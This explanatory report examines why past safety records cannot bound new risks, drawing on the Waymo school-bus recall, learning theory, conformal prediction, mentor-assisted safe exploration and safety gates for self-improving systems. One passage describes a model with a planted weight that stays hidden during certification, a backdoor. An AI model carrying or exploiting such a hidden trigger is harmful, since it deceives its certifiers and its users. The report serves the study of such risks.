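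Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. The system then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo says this behaviour began with the August release. It installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles that already had the fix. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

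Waymo said a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. However, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had made the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Two more followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, described the first in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop. The NTSB has not yet determined the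 probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report, states that the regulator acted because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

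The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the fix has been in place for a year, and over that time Waymo's weekly mileage grew from about two million to more than four million. The rate per mile could therefore have fallen a long way even if most of the incidents came after the fix. At least one of them, on 12 January, also involved a wrong answer from a person. But the tests that Waymo ran before installing the fix did not establish that its cars would stop passing school buses.

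### Old records and new software

None of this contradicts Waymo's crash statistics, because the incidents in the recall caused no crashes. A car could pass stopped school buses repeatedly without affecting the record. The more general problem is that the first 100 million miles came from earlier versions of the software. Waymo combines all releases in its results because splitting them up would leave too little data for firm conclusions. That is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but the combined figure is an average over past versions and may not apply to the next one.

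The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how long a new release would take to build its own safety record. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that the release has a lower rate. At four million miles a week, that would take three and a half weeks. Earlier releases had about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so showing that the new release is no worse than them would take 271 million miles without a serious crash. At the same pace, Waymo would have to drive for well over a year without changing the software.

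Statisticians have looked for ways to reuse part of an old safety record when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car with unchanged software that has driven safely through the winter and now faces the summer. A hypothetical assessor wants a failure rate below one in 1,000 driving scenarios and starts out 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor is 84.4 per cent confident that the car meets the target. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9 per cent. The winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little, because it cannot show whether summer is more dangerous.

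For a change of season, the assessor can base that 90 per cent on weather and traffic statistics. There is no similarly convenient evidence for a change of software, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave that case to future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to new versions of a car's software, but the assessor still has to supply some knowledge of how the old and new failure rates are related. Assuming that a new version is no worse than the old one can be a mistake, as with the August 2025 release, which handled school buses worse than its predecessor did.

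Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this kind of failure in 1993. Engineers often build trust in a product through a series of small improvements, each with its own period of successful use. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this works only if the interactions between parts are simple and well understood, since strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another that was not built for it. At Waymo, a new way of predicting other road users' behavior turned an existing courtesy feature into a hazard. Littlewood and Strigini's remedies include a safety monitor that is as independent as possible of the main control system. If developers leave the monitor unchanged when they update everything else, they do not have to start collecting evidence about how it works again with every release.

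## Why past data cannot bound a new kind of risk

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of failures that a test could have revealed, but not on the risk of a hazard that arises only from an action nobody has tried. Suppose a software agent has managed a company's files for a year and has run 100,000 commands without losing anything. The supplier of the storage system then adds a command called sweep, which frees disk space. The agent needs space but has never run sweep, so its record puts no bound on the chance that sweep will lose files.

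### Two worlds

Two descriptions of the world fit everything the agent has observed. In world A, sweep deletes temporary files. In world B, it also deletes the company's only backup. Every other command has the same effects in both. The argument that the agent's data cannot guarantee safety has four premises:

1. Until someone runs sweep, the two worlds produce the same observations with the same probabilities.
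2. The agent's choice depends only on its observations and perhaps on random numbers.
3. Running sweep in world B does serious harm the first time.
4. Nothing known beforehand rules out world B.

Since the agent sees the same things in both worlds, it runs sweep with the same probability, q, in both. In world B, q is also the probability of harm, so keeping the probability of harm to at most 0.001 requires q to be at most 0.001. The agent can meet that limit by almost always refusing to run sweep, but it would refuse just as often in world A, where sweep is harmless. Its data show that sweep is untried but not that untried commands are dangerous, so the refusal has to come from a rule someone adopted beforehand. A later section describes filters that enforce such rules.

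Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the designer considers only these two worlds and gives world B a probability of 1 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the observations' probabilities in the two worlds, which is exactly 1, so after another 100 million commands world B still has a probability of 1 per cent. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a short test slightly raises confidence that a system will run for a very long time, but here it doesn't raise it at all.

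Some of the premises can fail. Earlier data may carry information about the new command, for instance if sweep only combines old commands. The agent can also read the manual, ask a person or try sweep on a copy of the files. The argument still applies to whatever these observations don't settle, such as whether the manual is accurate or the copy has the same link to the backup. Where mistakes do little harm, the agent can run the command, repair any damage and learn from it. The next section deals with agents that have to explore when some mistakes are permanent.

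The most disputable premise is that nothing rules out world B. If the supplier's last 500 commands all did what their names suggested, most people would reasonably expect sweep to do so too. This expectation assumes that the supplier's commands resemble one another, which no observation so far confirms for sweep. The usual objections to the two-worlds argument all add a similar assumption, and any guarantee based on them depends on it.

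The argument also applies to two systems in one world. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes two models that gave identical predictions during certification, although one had a weight planted on an input that was inactive at the time. Their accuracy, calibration and error bounds matched to machine precision. When the input became active, their accuracies diverged to 0.82 and 0.41. The paper's theorem covers only certificates based on predictions, and inspecting the models' internals could have revealed the weight.

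### No free lunch

The best-known general result of this kind is the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible cases, and any prediction is right about both kinds in one case, right about only one kind in two cases, and wrong about both in one case. The average error is one half, the same as for guessing. The same count applies to a guard that sorts actions by three yes-or-no features and has data on six of the eight types.

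Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version. If all possible targets count equally, any two learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases outside the training set, for suitable measures of error such as the number of mistakes. A low error rate on a large training set, even with a simple class of rules, therefore does not by itself make a low error rate on unseen cases probable.

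In learning theory, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ over the data drawn, that the error rate is at most ε. The two results are compatible because a PAC bound limits the average error over all the cases that the data source produces, including those already seen. If the source never produces sweep, errors about sweep add nothing to the average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that counting all targets equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In their view, a learning algorithm takes both data and a model that limits what the world may be like, and its guarantees hold relative to that model. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, defends the equal count as only a mathematical tool. He adds that a designer who points out that real problems are not spread evenly must also argue that they are spread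 in a way that favours the chosen algorithm.

This dispute matters less for safety than for learning in general. A guarantee must hold in every world that the assumptions allow, so one bad world defeats it without any averaging over worlds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's model-relative guarantees also have the same form as the prior guarantees in this report, which hold only under listed assumptions.

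### When the rules stay the same

One might hope that the rules of cause and effect stay fixed and only the situations change. Researchers in machine learning study this under the name of domain adaptation. The learner receives labelled examples from an old setting and unlabelled examples from a new one. A guard would have past actions with known outcomes, and new actions whose outcomes nobody has seen yet. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions:

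- **The same labels.** Any given input has the same chance of being dangerous in both settings. The technical name is covariate shift.
- **Similar inputs.** Inputs from the two settings fall in similar proportions into the regions that the learner's rules can tell apart.
- **A shared rule.** At least one rule available to the learner has a low error rate in both settings.

Similar inputs and a shared rule are enough for learning to succeed. If only one of these holds, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, however much data it has, even if the labels are the same.

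In one of their examples, points are numbered along a line. All the training examples lie at odd numbers and are safe, while all the later cases lie at even numbers and are dangerous. The labeling rule never changes, since even numbers were always dangerous. With enough points, a learner that can only divide the line at a threshold can barely tell the two sets apart. It learns to call everything safe and is then wrong about nearly every later case.

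Ben-David and colleagues prove this by constructing two ways of labelling the new cases, both consistent with everything the learner receives. The learner's error rates under the two labellings always add up to 1, so under at least one of them it has at least a 50 per cent chance of getting half or more of the new cases wrong. They also examined a popular remedy, which gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new cases. It cut the error rate from 1 to 0 in one example and raised it from 0 to 1 in another with identical data.

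The theorems apply only while the learner has no labelled examples from the new setting. Sangfor's guard, described earlier, avoided this limit by collecting at least 30 examples of each new threat, but only after the threat had got through. Labels don't have to come from failures if someone can check a case without causing the harm. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) concerns power grids, which should survive the loss of any single component. A learned controller can push a grid into more stressed conditions than those in the historical data, which invalidates a certificate based on that data. Its method runs real checks on a fresh sample of current conditions and uses the learned predictor only to decide what to check.

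### Smoothness and physics

If similar actions have similar effects, we can use data about one action to bound the risk of another. Suppose a car takes 40 metres to stop in a test at 20 m/s, and an engineer knows that each extra metre per second adds at most 6 metres. The car will then stop within 46 metres at 21 m/s and within 100 metres at 30 m/s. If it brakes at 5 m/s², the actual distances are 44.1 and 90 metres. Smoothness therefore gives a guarantee about untried speeds, though the bound is looser for speeds further from the one tested.

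The 6 metres cannot come from the test alone, because the stopping distance could jump between any two speeds that nobody has compared. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that an arbitrarily small shift in the inputs can raise a classifier's error rate from 0 to 1 unless both the labels stay fixed and there is a certified limit on how sensitive the classifier's error is to its input. For software commands, it is often unclear what "similar" means, since a single character can change which folder a command deletes.

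Physics can provide a stronger assumption. The formula v²/(2a) covers every speed because it follows from the laws of motion and a lower limit on braking. Those laws also rest on past observations, but the designer can state the laws and the limit, and engineers can check them before anyone relies on the car. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for a controller trained on a simplified model of a machine and then moved to the full model. Under six assumptions, which together limit the mismatch between the models, it gives a minimum probability that the machine stays safe up to a chosen time. The guarantee is stronger when the machine's inner controller follows commands more closely.

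### Broad training

Modern systems learn from large and varied data, and they often cope with cases that their designers never considered. EVOLVE, for example, blocked dangerous instructions to a robotic arm although its library came from text tasks. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, is designed in part to limit how often a summary leaves out important information. When the researchers set its threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, the violation rate stayed within the 15 per cent target in 19 of 20 cases and was 15.5 per cent in the other. The formal guarantee applied to none of these transfers. Much of the success came from a safety margin, since the violation rate had been well below the target on the original data.

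Safety learned in training can also fail to transfer. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms to manage blood sugar in simulated diabetes patients within safety limits. Policies that met the limits in training frequently violated them on new patients. A filter that used a learned model of the patient to block unsafe doses increased the time spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14 per cent for strong baselines. The new patients all had diabetes, so this was only a mild change from training.

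Broad training gives a guarantee only if we assume either that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data, which gives a PAC bound, or that the system has learned features that determine danger everywhere. Good results on the training data do not establish the second assumption. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple counterexample in which a system learns features that look the same in the old and new settings, does well in the old one and still fails in the new one. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under assumptions far stronger than covariate shift alone, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

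### Detecting novelty

A system might not need to predict the outcome of a new situation if it can recognise that the situation is new and stop. Engineers call this recognition out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn this from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if one algorithm, given enough data, gets as close as desired to the best rule available to it for every combination of familiar and new inputs in a specified family.

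If the family contains every combination, detection is not learnable with any non-trivial class of rules. One reason is overlap, where the same input can be either familiar or new. Even without overlap, the standard neural networks that Fang and colleagues studied can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs are always finite in number, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels, so this is little help in practice.

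They also proved that a method that measures the distance to the nearest known examples can succeed if new inputs always keep some minimum distance from familiar ones and all inputs lie in a bounded region. A designer who relies on detection is therefore assuming that new hazards will look different from familiar inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turned several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the unknown problem. The detector then succeeds eventually, but the designer may be unable to tell in advance how much data it will need.

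A familiar input can also become dangerous in a new way. If the supplier changes what an old command does, the command still looks the same. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests such changes on certified systems that answer some requests and decline others. At a severity of 5 per cent, fresh labels restored the share of correct answers to 0.913, but the system then answered only about half as many requests. At 10 per cent, it declined them all. Monitoring detected a 2.5 per cent change only 11.3 per cent of the time within 2,000 checks, and the system continued to serve users during those checks.

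Even a perfect detector only identifies what is new. The agent with the sweep command already has one, since it can search its own records, but it still needs a rule for what to do next.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around any predictor's output without assuming that the predictor is good. Suppose a program predicts stopping distances, and its maker compares 99 predictions with measurements. The 90th smallest error is 3 metres. The method then predicts that the next stopping distance will be within 3 metres of the program's figure, and this is right with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

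The proof assumes only that the new stop is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 stops was equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and if it ranks among the first 90, it is at most 3 metres. The first stop on ice after 99 on dry roads is not exchangeable with them, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The 90 per cent is also an average over all kinds of stops. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. A 95 per cent guarantee for each patient would be better, but earlier researchers had proved that, when the features vary continuously, any method that achieves this for all possible distributions must give intervals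 of infinite average length at almost every point.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95 per cent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Demanding 99.5 per cent coverage overall is a crude way to meet it, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5 per cent of its members. They proved that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the distribution. Useful intervals become possible if the designer names a limited set of groups in advance and has enough data on each, but a designer cannot name a new kind of risk in advance and has no data on it.

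*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the method to agents' actions. It shows that a conformal filter with n labelled examples of a violation has to block every action if the permitted miss rate is below about 1/(n + 1). To meet a limit of 1 per cent without blocking everything, the filter needs about 99 examples. With no examples, it can meet a limit below 100 per cent only by blocking every action.

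### Adaptive conformal prediction

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a way to do without exchangeability. Their method widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. If α is the target error rate and α(t) is the rate that the method aims for at step t, the update is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

where err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

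number of misses = αT + (α(1) − α(T+1))/γ

The last term stays bounded because once α(t) falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and the method cannot miss. With a target of 10 per cent and γ = 0.005, the observed error rate is within 181/T of the target. After 10,000 steps it lies between about 8.2 and 11.8 per cent, whatever the data. In a test on share prices, the method kept its error rate near the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed version failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

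This guarantee holds without assumptions about the future, but it does not contradict the two-worlds argument. It allows the misses to come first, and it relies on a rule fixed in advance to fall back on an interval that contains every possible value. It also controls only the long-run share of errors, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it a weaker guarantee.

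Suppose a car makes ten predictions a second, with its calibration data fixed. Every 20 seconds, it faces a two-second emergency in which all 20 predictions miss, followed by 18 seconds of ordinary driving in which all 180 succeed. Each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so α(t) falls from 0.10 to 0.01 during the emergency and then returns to 0.10. This cycle can repeat indefinitely with an error rate of exactly 10 per cent, as promised, even though every prediction made during an emergency is wrong. In a longer emergency, α(t) would fall below zero after 23 misses in a row. At 20 m/s, the car would have travelled 46 metres by then, more than its stopping distance.

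Engineers now use the method in safety filters for machines, as in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026). *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out that the standard form limits how often violations occur but not how severe they are, and proposes to regulate both. A crash could then count for more than a slight overshoot, provided someone has rated its severity. *When World Models Lie* (2026) covers robots that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Its method makes the robot most cautious at the start of a run, when data are scarcest, and then adjusts the caution to the model's prediction errors. In one case study, those errors triggered a switch to a safe fallback early enough to avoid a collision. But the paper's theorem limits only the share of time steps with large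 prediction errors, and it assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the earlier ones.

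## Learning when a mistake cannot be undone

Small risks add up over a long run. The car in the earlier example had a 0.9999 chance of staying safe at each step, independent of the other steps. An agent with the same chance of avoiding irreparable harm at each step has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps without causing any. With any constant failure rate above zero, an agent that runs for long enough will almost certainly fail.

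An agent can hope to run forever without a failure only if its failure chance keeps falling, and falls quickly enough. If δ(n) is the chance of failure at step n, and is always below 1, the chance of never failing is

(1 − δ(1)) × (1 − δ(2)) × (1 − δ(3)) × …

This product stays above zero exactly when the sum δ(1) + δ(2) + δ(3) + … is finite. Failure chances of 0.01/n² add up to about 0.016, so the agent has a better than 98 per cent chance of never failing. Failure chances of 0.01/n also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the agent will almost surely fail eventually.

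Most systems lower their failure rate by learning from failures. If the first failure cannot be undone, the agent has to learn to avoid it some other way.

### Regret

Learning theorists usually measure success by regret, which is the total reward a good reference rule would have earned minus the total the learner earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, the average loss per step goes to zero. An algorithm with a regret of √T loses 1,000 units of reward in a million steps, or a thousandth of a unit per step. That is an excellent result for a program that chooses advertisements, but if each lost unit is a patient who dies in surgery, it means 1,000 more deaths than under the reference rule.

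Such guarantees assume the agent can make up for any mistake. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the usual forms of this assumption. Rewards may be bounded, so no single action can lose too much reward. The environment may reset after each episode, or the agent may be able to reach any state from any other. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) includes a simple example where, without some assumption about which states the agent can reach, no policy learns successfully in every possible environment.

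Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. This resembles the two-worlds argument about the sweep command, except that here the agent cannot refuse.

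### Curiosity and destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that must learn in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Some of these environments contain permanent traps. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, over time, in every environment in this class, its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. This is a weaker requirement than low regret, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as anything could there.

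Their theorem has two conditions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
- In the agent's actual environment, no course of action gives close to the maximum reward forever. They call this the No Heaven assumption.

Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacity, because a person or an autopilot that cannot destroy itself has lost most of its ordinary abilities.

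The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything repeatedly. Suppose it has run a certain command three times with dull results. Another environment matches the real one so far, but there a fourth run brings maximum reward forever. If the agent never runs the command again, it will permanently fall short of the optimum in that environment. So it has to run the command a fourth time, and the same reasoning then applies to a fifth. It also applies to every sequence of commands in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of those sequences has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent on each attempt, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

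The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and its first condition is very demanding. An agent need not meet that condition if its designer can rule out some environments in advance, such as those where deleting a disk for the fourth time brings paradise. Cohen and colleagues point out that Bayesian agents may stop exploring for a similar reason. In their example, one action always gives a reward of half a unit, while another gives nothing until some unknown date and one unit after that. The agent initially believes there is an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once early on is worth the risk, but after a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 103, so the agent stops trying it.

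They also mention that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough up would let him fly. He didn't think it likely and, because of what he already believed about falling, never tested it. That left the question open and meant giving up asymptotic optimality.

Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming every state is reachable from every other can do serious harm, though simplifying assumptions often do little. An algorithm built for one kind of measurement noise, for example, usually gets only slightly worse when the real noise is different. But the reachability assumption rules out traps, so an algorithm built on it has no reason to avoid them and can fail completely in a world that contains some.

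### Asking for help

An agent can learn whether an action is safe without trying it, by asking someone who already knows. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the rate at which it defers to the mentor goes to zero.

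The test of Mentee used a simulated grid of 100 squares, each with a one in five chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, and handed over about 7 per cent of its decisions to the mentor. But it has no guarantee of overall safety, because it can still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs and they are wrong.

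Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, made catastrophe itself the quantity to control. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ(t) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding it for the whole run is then the product

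μ(1) × μ(2) × … × μ(T)

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Total regret, not just the average per round, must go to zero as runs get longer. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should also go to zero. The agent never observes μ, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor did for another input, x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

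Even with this assumption, they proved that any agent whose share of questions goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, the run lasts a million rounds, and the interval is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Local generalization keeps the average risk of catastrophe from each mistake down to 0.000025, but together the mistakes leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

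This example works because the mentor's answers follow no pattern from one section to the next. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's regret and the rate at which it asks questions can both go to zero if it knows a suitably limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. One measure of how limited a class is is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some threshold" make up a class with VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes at a long distance and carries on at a shorter one. The result holds if the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs don't concentrate too heavily on particular values. It also holds when an adversary chooses each input, if the class meets the stricter condition of having a finite Littlestone dimension.

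The first part of the algorithm limits the number of mistakes. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weight whenever that policy disagrees with the mentor, and usually acts on a policy drawn according to the weights. The second part limits how much harm each mistake can do by having the agent ask for help whenever the input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor chose the action the agent is considering.

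For a one-dimensional input, leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/3) mistakes in T rounds, each of which adds at most T^(−2/3) to the risk. In a run of a million rounds, that is 100 mistakes adding at most 0.0001 each, for a total of at most 0.01. The agent asks for help in about a tenth of the rounds. The total risk is lower for longer runs because the designer sets a stricter threshold for asking.

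In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that have to earn reward in a world with irreversible changes, infinitely many states and no resets. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let each act separately, and compare their rewards. If the agent enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven, every later step therefore adds to the agent's loss, whereas asymptotic optimality would count the agent as a success. If the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe over the run is R, its total loss of reward is at most (T + 1) × R, roughly because one catastrophe can eliminate all the reward in the run. R approaches zero as runs get longer, so the average loss per step does too.

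### What the mentor supplies

In the sweep command example, a storage administrator who knows what the command does gives the agent different answers in the two worlds. The agent's observations therefore differ before any harm occurs, so the two-worlds argument no longer applies. Asking an administrator who is only guessing doesn't help, because the answer is the same in both worlds.

The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent can match a careless mentor perfectly and still cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. Where no such mentor exists, they suggest it may be better to avoid the application.

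The designer also supplies knowledge. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm takes the class of possible mentor policies as an input and needs an exact way to measure how similar two states are, although they describe their agent as starting with no prior knowledge of its environment. They compare the similarity measure to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

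The number of questions is another obstacle. If ten numbers describe each state, the theorem's bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls roughly as T^(−1/22), where T is the number of steps. Again leaving out constants, the bound is still about 53 per cent after a million steps and reaches 1 per cent only after 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions.

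Liaw and Plaut studied an agent without a mentor. For each input, the agent either follows an existing policy, which can earn at most one unit but lose any amount, or abstains, earning nothing and learning nothing about how the policy would have performed. They proved that always following the policy on the first input can make the expected loss infinite if extreme inputs are common enough. But no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero if every input is very unfamiliar, because the agent then has no safe way to learn whether the policy works.

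Their own algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs and stops acting where the evidence shows harm. For inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero. The designer relies on three assumptions instead of the mentor's knowledge: the policy works in familiar conditions, similar inputs have similar results, and abstaining is always safe. The last assumption is reasonable for a diagnostic program that can refer a patient to a doctor, but not for a car at 20 m/s, which has no neutral action.

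### Gates for systems that change themselves

Some learning systems propose changes to their own parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour. A gate can check each change and accept or reject it. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can keep the total risk finite without bringing improvement to a halt. Let δ(n) now be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe. Let TPR(n), the true positive rate, be the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

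- The sum of all δ(n) is finite, which leaves a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change.
- The sum of all TPR(n) is infinite, which rules out a gate that stays safe by eventually rejecting almost everything.

Suppose the gate bases its decision on certain features of the proposed change. Write P⁺ for the distribution of those features among safe changes and P⁻ for their distribution among unsafe ones. The main premise is overlap: wherever safe changes can land with positive probability, unsafe ones can land too. Scrivens then shows that at every step

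TPR ≤ C·δ^β

where β lies between 0 and 1, and C depends on how much the two distributions differ and not on the gate.

The proof is short. Let A be the set of feature values that the gate accepts, and let ρ be the ratio of the safe density to the unsafe density at each value. Then TPR is the integral of ρ over A with respect to P⁻. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives for any α > 1

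TPR ≤ (∫ ρ^α dP⁻)^(1/α) × (∫ dP⁻)^(1 − 1/α)

with both integrals taken over A. The second integral is simply δ. Extending the first one from A to all feature values can only make it larger, and the result no longer depends on the gate. That factor is C, and β is 1 − 1/α. The argument needs the two distributions to be close enough for C to be finite.

If the features follow two normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, α = 3 gives β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. A gate that accepts one unsafe change in a thousand can accept at most 2.7 per cent of safe ones. If it accepts one unsafe change in a million, the limit is 0.027 per cent.

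Suppose the designer makes δ(n) fall as c/nᵖ with p above 1, so that the total risk is finite. The upper bound on TPR(n) then falls as 1/n^(pβ), and its sum is also finite if pβ is above 1. With δ(n) = 0.01/n² in the same example, the values of TPR(n) add up to less than 0.5. Even if every proposed change were safe, the gate would on average accept fewer than one of them, however long it ran.

Scrivens notes an exception. If δ(n) = 1/(n·ln²n), the total risk is still finite, but the limits on TPR(n) add up to infinity, so the best possible classifier may meet both conditions. With normal distributions it does, because its TPR(n) eventually stays above 1/n. Scrivens treats this as an edge case, but the designer decides how fast δ falls and can choose this schedule. The theorem therefore rules out gates that tighten according to a power law, but not learned gates in general.

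Scrivens has a second result for runs of limited length, which covers the slower schedule too. If the values of δ add up to 1 over a million changes and the means are one standard deviation apart, the values of TPR can add up to at most 87. This limit is severe, but it depends heavily on the features. If the means are five standard deviations apart, the same formula gives a limit of almost 600,000.

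### Eighteen classifiers and a ball

Scrivens tested gates in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). The main system was a neural network with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. Random changes to a safe version left it safe about 19 per cent of the time. Scrivens used eighteen classifier set-ups to pick out the safe changes, and none met the two conditions.

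Three were gates designed for the task. The first never updated, and it accepted 37 per cent of unsafe changes and 42 per cent of safe ones. The second retrained every 50 steps and rejected every change after step 42. The third combined a learned boundary with a control barrier function and accepted 9 per cent of unsafe changes and 5 per cent of safe ones. The other fifteen were standard methods trained on 1,000 examples. Two of them, both deep neural networks, classified every training example correctly but accepted many unsafe changes in the test.

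These results show that the classifiers were poor, but they barely test the theorem. Many of the gates accepted unsafe changes at a roughly constant rate, and any constant rate above zero violates the first condition, however good the classifier is. A test of the theorem would have to tighten each gate over time and measure how many safe changes it still accepted.

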